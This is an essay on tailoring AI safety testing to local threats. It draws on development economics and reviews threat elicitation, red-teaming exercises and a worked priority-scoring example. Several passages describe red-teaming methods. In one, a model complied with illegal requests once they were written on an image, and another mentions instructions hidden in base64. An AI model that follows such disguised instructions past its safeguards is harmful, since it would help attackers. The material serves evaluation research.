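Countries can import institutions as well as technology. In *Building State Capability* (2017), Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock use the term isomorphic mimicry for a government's adoption of the outward form of a successful institution, such as its laws, organisation chart or procedures, without the ability to do what the original does. The term comes from biology, where a harmless species may gain protection by looking like a dangerous one. Similarly, donors and foreign partners may keep supporting an agency because it resembles their own, which removes much of the pressure to make it work. The main cause here is weak incentives, although governments that copy an institution's form often copy its priorities too.

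A ministry could set up an AI safety institute, run a well-known foreign benchmark on the chatbots that its hospitals use and publish the grades without finding out whether the chatbots give patients dangerous advice. But a local threat profile can just as easily be produced for show. A consultant can fill in a template with a few local place names and a ranked list of dangers in an afternoon. If nobody uses the list to decide what to test, or nobody can block a system that fails, the local version does no more for safety than the imported one and costs more.

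Moscona, Nunn and Robinson (2026) argue in *Searching for Fish in Trees (緣木求魚)?* that many of the most successful development efforts of recent decades took a society's existing norms and ways of organising itself as given, and designed technologies, institutions and incentives to work within them. For AI safety testing, this would mean asking who in a country already hears about harm and has the standing to act on it, before founding a new body on a foreign model.

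### Technologies that travelled well

Plenty of imported technology has worked. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research showing that mobile phones helped fishermen in Kerala, India, find buyers. They also cite very large gains in life expectancy in developing countries from antibiotics and better public health measures after 1950, although those gains didn't bring faster economic growth. Mobile money reduced extreme poverty in Kenya, but it is a weaker example of imported technology because the service that made it famous, M-Pesa, was launched in Kenya and built around how Kenyans sent money home.

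In the 1990s, the American company Monsanto developed Bt cotton, a variety genetically modified to resist the bollworm, and India approved it in 2002. An economist writing on a World Bank blog calls it the biggest breakthrough in Indian cotton. This success is consistent with the mismatch argument even though a foreign company developed the technology, because the bollworm also attacks cotton in India, so the company's priorities and Indian farmers' needs happened to coincide. The economist also warns in the post that farm technology needs continual adaptation to local weather, soil and pests.

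The successes suggest that an imported technology tends to work when the thing it acts on is much the same everywhere, as with a radio signal or a bacterial infection, or when the recipient has the same problem as the inventor. A global default will serve most places well if chatbot safety is mostly like treating infections, but not if it is mostly like growing maize, where conditions differ from place to place.

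### Moving the research

The Green Revolution is poor evidence for keeping priorities that were set elsewhere, although both sides of the argument can cite it. Much of the money and expertise came from abroad, and the new seeds were planted in many countries. But philanthropists paid for breeding in and for the tropics, and the seeds did best where pests resembled those around the breeding centres. Foreign donors were therefore supporting a shift in priorities towards the tropics.

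Brazil's government went further in 1973 by founding Embrapa, a public research corporation, to develop technology for the country's own farms. One of the founders, Eliseu Alves, later said that Brazil's farms had potential but no science suited to them. Embrapa opened centres across the country, including in regions with little research or farming, and trained scientists to staff them. These scientists developed hundreds of crop varieties, including the first soybeans that could grow in the tropics, and ways to treat the acid soils of central Brazil.

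*Public R&D Meets Economic Development* (Akerman, Moscona and colleagues, 2026) uses the CVs of more than 35,000 researchers and the titles of 1.3 million articles to study how Embrapa changed Brazilian research. Embrapa's scientists were considerably more likely than other Brazilian researchers to write about a Brazilian ecosystem, a major Brazilian pest or one of the staple crops the founders singled out. When Embrapa opened a centre focused on a particular crop or ecosystem, scientists outside Embrapa also published more on that subject. Scientists were more productive at Embrapa than elsewhere, by enough to outweigh the disadvantages of working in a remote region.

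Akerman and colleagues tested whether farmers benefited by calculating how closely each municipality's climate, terrain and soil resembled those around the most similar Embrapa centre open at the time. Each new centre made Embrapa's research more relevant to some municipalities than to others, including places hundreds of kilometres away. Where the resemblance increased, productivity rose for the crops that Embrapa worked on but showed no effect for other crops, a difference that is hard to explain by better roads or a general boom. The gains were small in the first decade and grew after that.

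Akerman and colleagues estimate that Embrapa raised Brazil's agricultural productivity by 110 percent and returned 17 times its cost. That figure includes the failed projects. They also estimate from their model that more than two thirds of the benefit would have been lost if the whole budget had gone to one large centre in Rio de Janeiro, where agricultural research was concentrated before the 1970s. Any other single centre would have been almost as bad on average. Brazil gained because Embrapa's centres covered many kinds of land under one national organisation with one budget, not just because research moved out of Rio.

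This is strong evidence that a country can gain a great deal by setting its own research priorities, but Brazil is very large, and Embrapa at its peak cost about 1 percent of national agricultural output. *Inappropriate Technologies* (Zilibotti, 2022) lists market size and the efficiency of local innovation as problems for any plan to develop technology at home. A country of five million people can't run forty laboratories and probably can't write forty safety benchmarks.

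Moscona and Sastry conclude that growing agricultural research in Brazil, Russia, India and China could partly replace purely local research in low-income countries. In their model, the least productive countries gain on balance because the new research is more relevant to them. Lerner, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern outside farming in *Appropriate Entrepreneurship?*. As Chinese venture capital grew in a sector, entrepreneurs in other emerging markets started many more companies in it. An earlier version of the study attributes the effect to local investors and to new firms that resembled existing Chinese ones. Lerner and colleagues conclude that many developing countries benefited from more suitable business models.

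This weakens the case for building every safety test from scratch in every place. Spanish-speaking countries with similar banks could share a good test for bank fraud, and a benchmark from Lagos might serve Accra better than one from California. A test is likely to transfer well when a deployment faces threats similar to those the test's writers face, which may have little to do with nationality.

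### Where seeds and safety tests differ

The main parallel between the two fields is well supported. Researchers in both work mostly on what they can see around them, and a few countries do most of the research. The patent counts are better evidence of this than anything available for AI, where the reviews of languages and harm categories measure coverage less directly. The effects of this skew are less certain, because seeds and safety tests differ in several ways, some of which could make the effects worse for AI and others milder.

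Software takes much less time and effort to adapt than seed. A breeder needs several growing seasons to produce a new variety, and a farmer who tries one takes a risk. The podcast *Why farmers struggle to adopt new agricultural technology* (Phillips, Laajaj and Macours, 2026) reports that the most skilled farmers try new methods first, make the most mistakes and lose the most from them, since each failed attempt takes a season. A tester can write a new prompt and run it the same day, and a developer can correct a model for every user at once. Gaps in evaluation coverage should therefore do less lasting damage than gaps in plant breeding, provided that somebody notices them. The effort also depends on the task. Somebody who knows Korean housing can rewrite a rental scam for Seoul in about an hour, whereas a dataset like AfriHate takes a large collaboration.

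Safeguards may also carry over more easily than resistance to a pest. In Moscona and Sastry's model, the harm from mismatch depends on how much of a technology is specific to its setting and how much works anywhere. A gene that makes maize toxic to rootworms is extremely specific to its setting. Koyejo's analysis suggests that refusals may be much more general, but knowledge of Korea's property registry or of medical terms in Tigrinya is about as specific as the gene. The farming evidence is therefore a better guide to failures of local knowledge than to failures to refuse.

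Attackers also change their methods faster than pests do. Pests evolve, but Moscona and Sastry could rely on ecological differences that they describe as essentially immutable. A map of where the stalk borer lives will still be useful in ten years, while a list of the frauds common in Manila may be out of date within months, partly because fraudsters abandon whatever stops working. A local threat profile therefore needs regular revision, which raises its cost. Rapid change also makes local knowledge more valuable, because victims and their banks see a new scam first, and test designers on another continent will hear about it late.

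Safety evaluations also differ from seeds in that they only produce information. Embrapa's research reached farmers as something they could plant, and they had every reason to want a better harvest. A safety evaluation helps nobody until a developer fixes the fault, a buyer chooses another system or a regulator steps in. In that respect it is more like the workplace technology that achieved nothing until managers had a reason to respond. A country could build a network of AI testing centres modelled on Embrapa's and see no benefit if developers ignored the results.

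Unsuitable seed is also easier to notice than an unsuitable safety test. A farmer usually finds out, and neighbours can see the damage in the field. Many farmers never buy the seed, which is why mismatch appears in Moscona and Sastry's data as seed that never crossed the border. The loss is a smaller harvest than suitable seed would have produced. An AI system given an unsuitable safety test still gets a grade, which looks the same whether the test covered the local threats or missed all of them. A hospital may then buy a system that it would have hesitated over if there had been no grade.

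Governments have also recorded farm yields for decades, which lets economists estimate the damage. Nobody keeps comparable records of the harm chatbots do in each country, so there is no AI counterpart to the 15 to 20 percent estimate. For example, a tenant who loses her deposit after a chatbot told her the contract looked fine will probably blame the landlord, and the police will record a fraud.

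## How can the threats facing one deployment be identified?

There is no central record of chatbot harm, so anyone who wants a local threat profile has to assemble it from other sources. This is called threat elicitation, the structured gathering of information about threats from records, experts and the people affected. Evaluators can use several methods, which differ greatly in cost and in what they tend to miss.

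### Crime and complaint records

The easiest place to start is with existing records, such as police statistics, complaints to banks, hospital incident reports and court judgments. An evaluator looks for harms that are common or severe, then asks whether the system could help the offender, mislead the victim or make the harmful mistake itself. For a chatbot that advises tenants in Incheon, an evaluator could find in an afternoon that South Korea has recognised more than 42,000 victims of jeonse fraud, and rank that fraud near the top of the list. Where the records are public, two analysts could probably cover the main threats in a few weeks.

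Records contain only what people report, and people report less when they distrust the police or expect nothing to come of it. Records also lag behind new scams and rarely mention whether a chatbot played a part. Because they follow legal definitions, they include few wrongs that the law permits or that officials commit. Public databases of AI incidents record the part that AI played, but they draw largely on press reports and so cover places with few journalists least well. A harm with thousands of entries almost certainly belongs in the profile, but a lack of entries doesn't rule a harm out.

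### Interviews

Interviews can reveal harms that nobody reports to the police. *Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts* (Dennison, Jain and colleagues, 2026) used them to study eight AI systems for health, farming, education and law in seven countries. The researchers read what each project had published, then interviewed ten developers and seven experts in the projects' fields for 60 to 90 minutes each. They sorted the transcripts under 63 labels and sent participants a seven-to-nine-page summary of their own project to correct. The study was about design in general, with safety as one of six themes, but the same procedure would work for identifying threats.

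That comes to between 17 and 26 hours of conversation, which most organisations could manage. But the interviewees were intermediaries. One of the systems exchanges text messages about health with some 350,000 women in Ghana, Kenya and Nigeria, and the researchers interviewed none of them. Developers and project managers know where a system tends to fail, but they hear about harm only when a user complains, and most of them want their project to look good. An evaluator with money for 20 interviews should probably hold at least half of them with users.

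Interviews are especially useful for estimating exposure, because people in different places use the same model for different things. Popken and Raman interviewed professionals and found that those in the Global South tended to use language models more ambitiously than those in the Global North. Singapore's small claims tribunals, for example, don't involve lawyers, so litigants get legal information from a chatbot. If it gives them wrong information, they may lose a valid claim. In South Africa, journalists use models for formulaic stories such as match reports, where a mistake that gets past the editor usually matters less. Interviewees in Singapore and Qatar described legal professionals using language models to translate interviews and documents, so a mistranslation could affect the outcome of a case. In parts of Mexico, a whole school may share one computer, so few pupils are exposed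 to anything a chatbot writes.

A tester who knew only that a model sometimes gets facts wrong could not have ranked these deployments. But the interviews covered 56 people in 24 countries, an average of just over two per country, spread across law, education and journalism. They are good evidence that use varies, but weak evidence of how people use models in any one country. A company could get much better figures from its own usage logs. None of the companies Popken and Raman spoke to reported having evaluated harms in many countries at once.

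### National laws and web searches

A government's rules are another ready-made list of what somebody considers dangerous. *ML-BENCH&GUARD* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives a safety benchmark, later renamed BabelSafe, from such rules. The current version uses 17 documents from 13 countries and regions, including the EU's AI Act and Saudi Arabia's AI ethics principles. GPT-5 extracts the prohibited conduct from each article separately. A second step splits compound rules, merges duplicates and groups the results into categories, all in the original language. Language models then generate requests that break each rule and similar requests that comply with it. Five models label the results, and the researchers discard any item on which fewer than four agree.

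This is quick, and when a law changes, the researchers can edit the rule and regenerate the prompts. The output also seems accurate. Legal professionals who spoke the relevant languages confirmed that the rules reflected the documents, and in the first version human annotators agreed with 94.3 percent of the labels on a sample. These checks show that the test matches the law, but they don't show whether the law covers the main dangers.

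AI laws mostly regulate the organisations that build and sell AI. The German list therefore has a category for conformity and CE marking, the EU's product-safety label, and the Japanese list has one for obstructing the promotion of research and development. South Korea's AI Basic Act yields seven categories, with a single rule under misconduct and fraud and no category for housing, so an evaluator working from the Act would not discover jeonse fraud. For a tenants' chatbot, tenancy law and the criminal code would be better starting points.

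The lists also vary for reasons unrelated to place. Zhao and colleagues attribute the differences between them to the number, scope and detail of the source documents. But the procedure produced nine categories for Spanish and thirteen for Italian, even though both lists come from the EU AI Act alone. Some of the source documents are also not in force. The Turkish source is a draft bill, and the American ones include an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. Zhao and colleagues state that the sources differ in legal status and that the benchmark doesn't establish whether anyone is complying with the law.

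A language model can also search the web for a country's scams, platforms and laws while native speakers check the results. Choi and colleagues used a similar method in XL-SafetyBench to identify 25 kinds of harm specific to each country. The method is fast, but it depends on what people have put online, which is limited in many languages. Native speakers can also spot a scam the model invented far more easily than one it missed.

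### A vote among experts

In structured expert judgement, specialists follow a fixed procedure that sets what each must contribute and how the group turns their answers into a ranking. One well-documented example is a red-teaming challenge held in late 2024 by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) with the nonprofit Humane Intelligence. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), partner institutes in nine Asian countries, one in each, helped find a total of 54 experts in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies.

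The experts met in two online workshops in October. The organisers gave them nine categories of bias based on BBQ, a benchmark of social biases in the United States, and asked each expert for at least ten examples in English and their own language. After an open discussion, the experts voted on the categories of greatest concern in their countries.

| Country | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
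| China | National identity | Geography | Gender |
| India | Caste | Religion | Gender |
| Indonesia | Socio-economic status | Geography | Religion |
| Japan | Gender | Socio-economic status | Race or ethnicity |
| Malaysia | Race or ethnicity | Religion | Socio-economic status |
| Singapore | Race or ethnicity | Religion | Socio-economic status |
| South Korea | Gender | Geography | Physical appearance |
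| Thailand | National identity | Socio-economic status | Geography |
| Vietnam | Geography | Gender | Age |

Two short workshops produced a ranking for nine countries that includes concerns an American list would miss. Caste came first in India, although it wasn't among the nine categories. The Vietnamese experts chose age because people there tend to be biased against the young. The organisers' choice of categories also influenced the results. IMDA describes physical appearance as a category unique to South Korea, but it is on BBQ's original list. The organisers had left it out of their version and included geography.

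No country put sexual orientation or disability in its top three, although both had come up. The Indonesian experts described a stereotype that links gay people with AIDS and immorality, and the South Koreans mentioned negative attitudes towards people who use wheelchairs. This kind of vote favours threats that concern most of the voters, so a threat that is severe for a small group can easily be left out.

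IMDA reports that participants quickly reached consensus, which may mean that the answers were obvious or that the first confident speakers persuaded everyone else. The Delphi method, a common procedure for expert judgement, addresses this problem by having experts answer privately, read an anonymous summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. The organisers could have held a private vote before the discussion with almost no extra effort.

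In November the experts travelled to Singapore to test four models, writing as ordinary users rather than attackers. They flagged 2,209 responses, and trained annotators accepted 1,335 of them as biased. An online round with 308 participants added another 1,887. In the Singapore round, 69.4 percent of the accepted responses were in regional languages and 30.6 percent in English. These percentages don't measure how often the models failed in each language, and IMDA acknowledges that the participants' language skills influenced them.

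The scoring also shaped the results. Participants earned three points for drawing out a bias with one message but only one point if they needed three messages, plus a bonus for covering at least four of the five categories. IMDA wanted short prompts that it could later turn into a benchmark. A single exchange was enough in 86.1 percent of the successes. A contest like this will rarely find harm that builds up over a long conversation, such as a lonely teenager's growing dependence on a chatbot. Red teamers elsewhere have the same weakness. Only three of the 22 whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed had developed techniques for longer conversations.

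The organisers had also settled on bias before the experts met, so jeonse fraud could not have come up however much the Korean experts knew about it. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes the follow-up, in which more than 80 participants from 14 Asian countries tested for data leakage, again a single subject. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) discusses an American exercise open to any adult resident. Its 457 participants searched for failures in three scenarios that a government programme had already defined: harmful advice on food, faulty travel plans and film spoilers. Kennedy and colleagues hope that public exercises will help civil society to set the agenda for AI. For that to happen, the public would have to help choose the scenarios as well as test them.

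The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a red team's make-up and instructions can significantly affect which risks it covers, and that not finding a risk doesn't mean the risk is low.

### Community workshops

Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Going PLACES*, used a slower method, training people in four places to look for failures themselves. The team, mostly from Google, tested models that generate images from written prompts. It signed contracts with universities in Cape Coast, Ghana; Kano, Nigeria; and two Indian cities, Mangalore in Karnataka and Phagwara in Punjab. It avoided capitals, and in India it also avoided the biggest cities, because their residents are already better represented in AI testing.

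Each contract covered up to 15 lecturers as supervisors and up to 200 students, who were to produce 5,000 adversarial prompts in 12 weeks. Payments to the universities averaged $120 to $150 for each student and supervisor. The Indian universities gave students a fixed sum with weekly quotas, while the Nigerian and Ghanaian ones paid per prompt and added incentives such as certificates or internet data. For the 524 students identified in the records and up to 60 supervisors, payments would total between $63,000 and $88,000, and staff time would add considerably to that.

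The project began with online workshops on how image generators work, what harm they can do and how an innocent-looking prompt can produce a harmful picture. In later sessions at the universities, students drew on local metaphors and symbols that a model might misread. In Nigeria, some students flagged a picture of a cat's eye, generated from a prompt in Pidgin, because people there associate cats with witchcraft. During the main phase, a student typed a prompt, looked at 12 images from several models, flagged any that seemed harmful and answered questions about the kind of harm and the group it targeted. Supervisors checked the submissions.

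The students flagged 26,139 prompt-image pairs. There were probably more than 524 students, because a data-processing fault left 58 percent of the records without an identifier, as Rastogi and colleagues note beside the Karnataka count.

The work could be distressing, so the team warned students about disturbing images, let them drop out at any time and, in Punjab, paid for access to a counsellor. About 39 percent of the students there used it. Rastogi and colleagues mention no counsellor at the other three universities, where students had a list of outside resources. Similar projects should include counselling in their basic budget.

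Rastogi and colleagues compared the results with those from Adversarial Nibbler, an earlier online challenge open to anyone, to find out what the local approach had added. Adversarial Nibbler used the same interface and instructions, and an estimated 57 percent of its participants were in North America.

| | PLACES | Adversarial Nibbler |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged prompt-image pairs | 26,139 | 3,025 |
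| Identified submitters | 524 | 104 |
| Languages in the prompts | 25 to 55 per region | 21 |
| Prompts with a culturally specific term | 58% | 74% |

The last row shows that local participants supplied a smaller share of local content than the online challenge did. Only Nigeria, at 71 percent, came close to the challenge, and Punjab had the lowest share at 50 percent. Rastogi and colleagues point out that the cultural references in PLACES were spread over more subjects. The online prompts focused heavily on art, while the students wrote more about food, places, rituals, social relations and law.

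The measure is also crude. A language model did the counting, and its instructions treated "Black man", "African people" and "Beijing" as culturally specific, so a prompt about an African village by someone in Ohio counted as much as one about the local market by a student in Kano. A few prolific people can also distort a small open contest, and one person wrote much of the Adversarial Nibbler material that has no counterpart in PLACES. The 74 and 58 percent figures therefore don't show that either method is better at finding local threats. Better evidence for the local method is that only 83 prompts appeared in both sets and that many of the students' prompts formed clusters specific to one region.

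Some of that difference came from coaching. The researchers encouraged students to draw on their own surroundings and everyday language, and sent supervisors monthly examples of novel and repetitive prompts. A prompt for the house of a primary school teacher in Kano was a good example, while "Indian man" was too broad and "national flower of india" too familiar. The online challenge had nothing comparable, so the comparison can't separate the effect of living in Kano from the effects of training, pay and feedback. The participants were also all students, so they were younger, better educated and probably more exposed to Western media than their neighbours, and the teaching materials were in English.

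Many of the failures misrepresented a culture. The models gave the goddess Saraswati a guitar instead of a veena, showed burgers in place of Indian street food and confused the festival of Diwali with Holi. A prompt for a surgeon from the Ewe, a people of Ghana and its neighbours, produced a white man operating on a sheep. These mistakes can be insulting, and in large numbers they may make a culture harder to see. Other failures were more serious, such as pictures that associated Kashmiris with violence. But a count of flags doesn't distinguish a wrong instrument from an incitement to attack a neighbour. ShieldGemma 2, a model that screens images for violence, sexual content and dangerous content, rated 55.5 percent of the flagged images as safe, probably both because its categories are too narrow and because many of the images weren't dangerous.

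### Who speaks for a place

Development agencies have long experience of asking communities what they need. The World Bank (2012) said in a press release that it had spent $85 billion on local participatory projects over ten years. In *Localizing Development*, Bank economists Mansuri and Rao (2013) found that the people who take part in such projects tend to be male, and to be richer, better educated and better connected than those who don't. One result is elite capture, in which a local elite steers a project towards its own preferences. The risk is greater in communities that are poor, remote or very unequal, which are often the ones that participation is supposed to help.

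Mansuri and Rao distinguish organic participation, which local activists start themselves, from induced participation, which a government or donor organises. The exercises in Singapore and at the four universities were induced. *Red Teaming for Trust* (Kundu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 54 experts in Singapore represented academic and research institutions. According to the University of Tokyo (2024), Japan's six participants came from two leading universities, a national research centre for language models, the government's AI safety institute and a deep learning association. They may well have known a lot about prejudice in Japan, but their institutions would be a poor place to find out what worries a Vietnamese trainee in a Japanese factory.

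Getting more people to take part doesn't necessarily give them more influence. Sheely (2015) studied a randomised experiment in Kenya in which an environmental organisation mobilised residents to attend a local planning meeting. Many more of them took part, but the final plan was no more likely to include the projects that citizens had requested. The intervention only changed how the plan departed from those requests, which suggests that those in control had adapted.

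This is a serious problem for local threat profiles, but it isn't a reason to leave the choice to developers abroad, who are a smaller and more distant elite. Rao advised development projects to combine participation from below with supervision from above, and evaluators could do something similar. They could interview groups separately, so that tenants don't have to describe fraud in front of landlords, and include a severe threat to a small group without requiring it to win a vote. They could also record who raised each threat, so that if the final ranking omits what weaker groups asked for, the omission is at least visible.

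### When the law or the majority is part of the danger

Suppose that an evaluator does all this well, everyone has a say, and insults to religion rank first in the profile and homosexuality second. A developer who trained a model to avoid those "threats" would help the majority police a minority. Better participation doesn't solve this, because the profile already accurately reflects what most people there think.

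In PLACES, students flagged pictures of a Hindu man eating beef, a Christian praying to Jesus in Mecca and a Christian choir singing carols outside a mosque in Hyderabad. Some of these pictures could be used to provoke violence, but singing carols near a mosque isn't an attack on anyone. One prompt that the research team circulated as a good example was for a picture of India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, supporting all genders. The image may have mocked him, or mocked transgender people, but a filter trained on flags like this could block the subject altogether. Rastogi and colleagues use "normative dissonance" as a descriptive term for such cases and leave open how a model should respond.

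Deriving threats from law makes the problem worse, because the state then decides what counts as a threat. China's measures on generative AI, one of Zhao and colleagues' sources, prohibit content that incites subversion of state power. A Chinese court jailed the writer Liu Xiaobo, who later won the Nobel Peace Prize, on a charge of inciting subversion. A government is also unlikely to list itself as a threat. If the police use a chatbot to work out who wrote an anonymous complaint, the complainant faces a serious threat that no statute or crime register will list.

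The usual answer is to check a local threat profile against international human rights. The US Department of State's *Risk Management Profile for AI and Human Rights* (2025) argues that these rights apply everywhere and already give governments a shared language. The Global Network Initiative, a coalition of technology companies, investors, academics and civil society groups, starts from widely ratified treaties when it analyses government actions that threaten privacy, free expression or equal treatment. On this view, a local profile may add and rank threats but may not treat the exercise of a right as a harm.

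Evaluators can also test for human rights risks in some detail. Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models 1,152 scenarios involving trade-offs between human rights, covering 24 articles of the Universal Declaration in eight languages. *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (2025) builds on the UN's principles for business and combines rights that are the same everywhere with local context. Evaluators first choose tasks likely to threaten those rights in a particular deployment, then measure the scope, scale and likelihood of the risks, and finally interpret the results for each right.

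However, governments disagree about what the rights require. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lets them restrict speech to protect public order or morals, and some would defend a blasphemy law on those grounds. The UN committee that interprets the covenant considers such laws incompatible with it in nearly all circumstances, but it can't force a government to agree. China has signed the covenant but not ratified it, and Saudi Arabia has done neither. A company that wants to operate in these countries may have to follow their content rules even if its evaluators disagree with them.

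It also helps to require that every threat have a victim. Under this rule, blasphemy itself doesn't qualify, but a mob attack on someone accused of blasphemy does. Evaluators would therefore check whether the model helps to fabricate an accusation or identify a target, instead of whether it will discuss religion critically. The rule also allows the profile to include the state as a source of harm, since a police force can threaten people too. Some cases remain hard because people can sincerely regard an insult to their faith as an injury to themselves. Evaluators can limit the harm from misjudging these cases by also testing for excessive refusal, for instance by checking that a model that refuses to incite hatred of a minority will still explain that minority's legal rights.

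These methods don't work if the people who know about a threat can't safely describe it. A dissident won't bring up police surveillance in a workshop at a state university, and a gay student in Kano, where state law punishes homosexuality, takes a risk by bringing up homophobia in front of his lecturers. Evaluators would need to use confidential interviews, lawyers, exile groups or organisations abroad, though some of these groups have their own agendas or have lost touch with daily life. Someone the government can't punish or pressure would then have to decide whether the evidence goes into the profile. Critics of global defaults could fairly object that this gives outsiders a say again, but in such places a profile that only local authorities can approve will leave out the threats those authorities pose.

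## How does a local threat profile change what red teamers test?

To act on a local threat profile, a red team has to decide how many tests to run for each threat, what to type, and what counts as a failure. The work has five steps: describing each threat, scoring it, dividing the tests among the threats, writing scenarios, and revising the plan after incidents. Banks and software engineers have done versions of this for years. Several critics argue that AI red teamers tend to skip the early steps and go straight to attacking the model.

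### Red teaming without a threat model

Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that AI red teaming should become a branch of the older practice of cybersecurity red teaming, in which testers imitate a particular kind of attacker with particular goals, resources and habits. They compared 99 papers on AI red teaming with 69 on cyber red teaming. None of the AI papers reported the planning stage that comes before a cyber test, or a systematic analysis of where the system was vulnerable. None of the cyber papers described an attack on an AI component.

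Sinha and colleagues are especially critical of research on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Researchers compete for slightly higher attack success rates (ASR), often without stating who the attacker is or asking whether that person could find the same material with a web search. Sinha and colleagues recommend writing down a threat model, building attacker profiles from evidence, updating them often, and choosing targets by risk and likelihood of exploitation. These steps make up most of a local threat profile, though they don't use that term.

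A count of papers shows what researchers publish, which may differ from what companies do. OpenAI, for example, already states who faces each risk when it plans for outside red teamers. But the complaint has persisted. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) object that testers look for flaws in the model and overlook the people and institutions around it. They propose a loop in which testers use what they know about the deployment to set priorities for testing the model, then use the flaws they find to re-examine the deployment. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still suggested that the field could develop red-teaming requirements matched to different attackers, from persistent non-state groups to well-funded governments.

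Some people oppose merging AI red teaming with cybersecurity because, they argue, AI differs in kind from other software and borrowed rules would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers take the easiest way in, whether or not it runs through the AI. That is a good answer for threats that involve an attacker, but many local threats don't. A red team that starts by identifying the adversary could miss a mother who gets the wrong dose for her child.

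### Microsoft's experience with 100 products

Microsoft's red team avoids this problem by allowing the "actor" in a threat to be an ordinary user. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws eight lessons from more than 80 operations the team had carried out by October 2024.

The most important principle here is to start from the possible harm and work backwards to the attack. The harm depends on what the system can do and where people use it. The same model could do much more damage summarising patient records than helping with creative writing. Red teamers can also rule out some tests based on what the model can do. A small model that can't read base64, a way of encoding text as a string of characters, won't follow malicious instructions hidden in it, so testing for that attack would probably waste effort.

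Simple methods often worked as well as sophisticated ones. One model that could read images usually refused illegal requests in text but often complied when the team wrote the same instructions on an image. In a video-processing product, the weak point was outdated ordinary software, which a test of the model alone would have missed.

Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful output is probably worse when an innocent user triggers it than when an attacker forces it out, yet most safety research assumes an attacker. Their team has therefore posed as users who were grieving or considering self-harm. It also asked an image generator for pictures of secretaries and bosses without specifying their sex, generated many images for each prompt, and labelled them by hand.

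The remaining lessons concern the limits of red teaming. Red teaming can find new kinds of harm, while benchmarks measure kinds already defined. Automation lets a team try many more attacks, but people still have to choose which risks to test, and medical experts have to judge medical answers. Harms such as bias are common and hard to measure. Language models make old security problems worse and add new ones. The work never ends, so Microsoft alternates between breaking a model and fixing it.

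All this comes from a company's account of its own practice, and no comparison team worked from a default list. One of its findings counts against local testing. Microsoft did the final training of its Phi-3.5 models only in English, but their refusals carried over "surprisingly well" to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. Those languages have plenty of digital text, and Bullwinkel and colleagues leave open whether refusals would also carry over to languages with little.

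### Scoring threats for an assistant in northern Nigeria

That question matters for Hausa, among other languages. Suppose a hypothetical organisation runs a farm and health assistant in Hausa and English in northern Nigeria. All details about it here, including the numbers, are invented.

The organisation could describe each threat as Microsoft does, by listing the system, the actor, the steps that lead to the failure, the weakness behind it, and the impact. For a wrong dosage, the actor might be a father asking how much paracetamol syrup to give a two-year-old. The syrup comes in more than one strength, the assistant doesn't ask which bottle he has, and the child gets twice the right dose. This description is more useful to a tester than "medical misinformation" because it shows what to type and what to look for in the reply.

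Each threat then gets a score:

priority = exposure × severity × uncaught share

Exposure is the number of people a year who will be in a situation where the threat could arise. Severity is the harm it would cause if it did. The uncaught share is the proportion of the model's failures that no outside check, such as a pharmacist, a bank's fraud check or a well-informed relative, would catch. The estimates come from the records, interviews and usage logs used to build the profile.

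| Threat | Exposure | Severity | Uncaught share | Priority | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dosage | 200,000 | 5 | 0.8 | 800,000 | 61.5% |
| Mobile-money fraud | 20,000 | 10 | 0.9 | 180,000 | 13.8% |
| Self-harm | 4,000 | 50 | 0.8 | 160,000 | 12.3% |
| Incitement | 5,000 | 40 | 0.75 | 150,000 | 11.5% |
| Copyright | 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.8% |

Suppose a global default gives each of the five threats 20 percent of the tests. If the organisation follows the priorities instead, 41.5 percent of the tests move to wrong dosage. Copyright's share falls the most, from 20 percent to about 0.8 percent.

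Insurers use a similar calculation. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes pricing cover for AI systems by severity × probability × usage. The priority formula leaves out the probability that the model fails because the tests are meant to measure it. Multiplying the measured probability by the priority then gives the expected harm. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses the simplest version, multiplying the number of queries by the failure rate to get expected failures, and warns that this assumes independent queries under fixed conditions. That assumption does not hold when a fraudster rewords a request until it works.

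Multiplying by severity scores also requires the scores to be proportional to harm, so that a 50 is ten times as bad as a 5. Most five-point scales in risk registers don't guarantee this. Here the organisation has decided that one case of self-harm is as bad as ten wrong doses, which is a value judgement that data can't settle.

### How easily the ranking changes

Revising one estimate can change both the top threat and how many tests move away from the default. Suppose a doctor points out that most wrong doses do little damage, and the organisation lowers their severity from 5 to 1. Wrong dosage falls to a priority of 160,000, or 24.2 percent of the new total, which ties it with self-harm. Fraud becomes the top threat with 27.3 percent. Only 18.5 percent of the tests would now move away from the default, less than half as many as before.

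The middle of the table is even less stable. If neighbours and local leaders catch 5 percent of the incitement instead of 25 percent, incitement rises from fourth place to second. Copyright's rank is more stable, since its severity would have to be 15 times higher for it to tie with incitement. The organisation can be confident that copyright deserves few tests here, but should be much less confident about the order of the other four.

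Good usage data are scarce, so even exposure, which should be the easiest term to estimate, is hard to pin down. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) had no real data on how often users bring a model each kind of task, so it simulated usage from existing benchmarks, and it warns that such stand-ins are unsuitable for real deployments. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) treats each share of usage as a range that narrows as the log grows, and carries that uncertainty through to the final result. An organisation could do the same with all three terms, calculate the ranking at both ends of each range, and move tests away from the default only where the change holds at both ends. For a new service with no logs, that may mean moving few tests.

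### Dividing the tests

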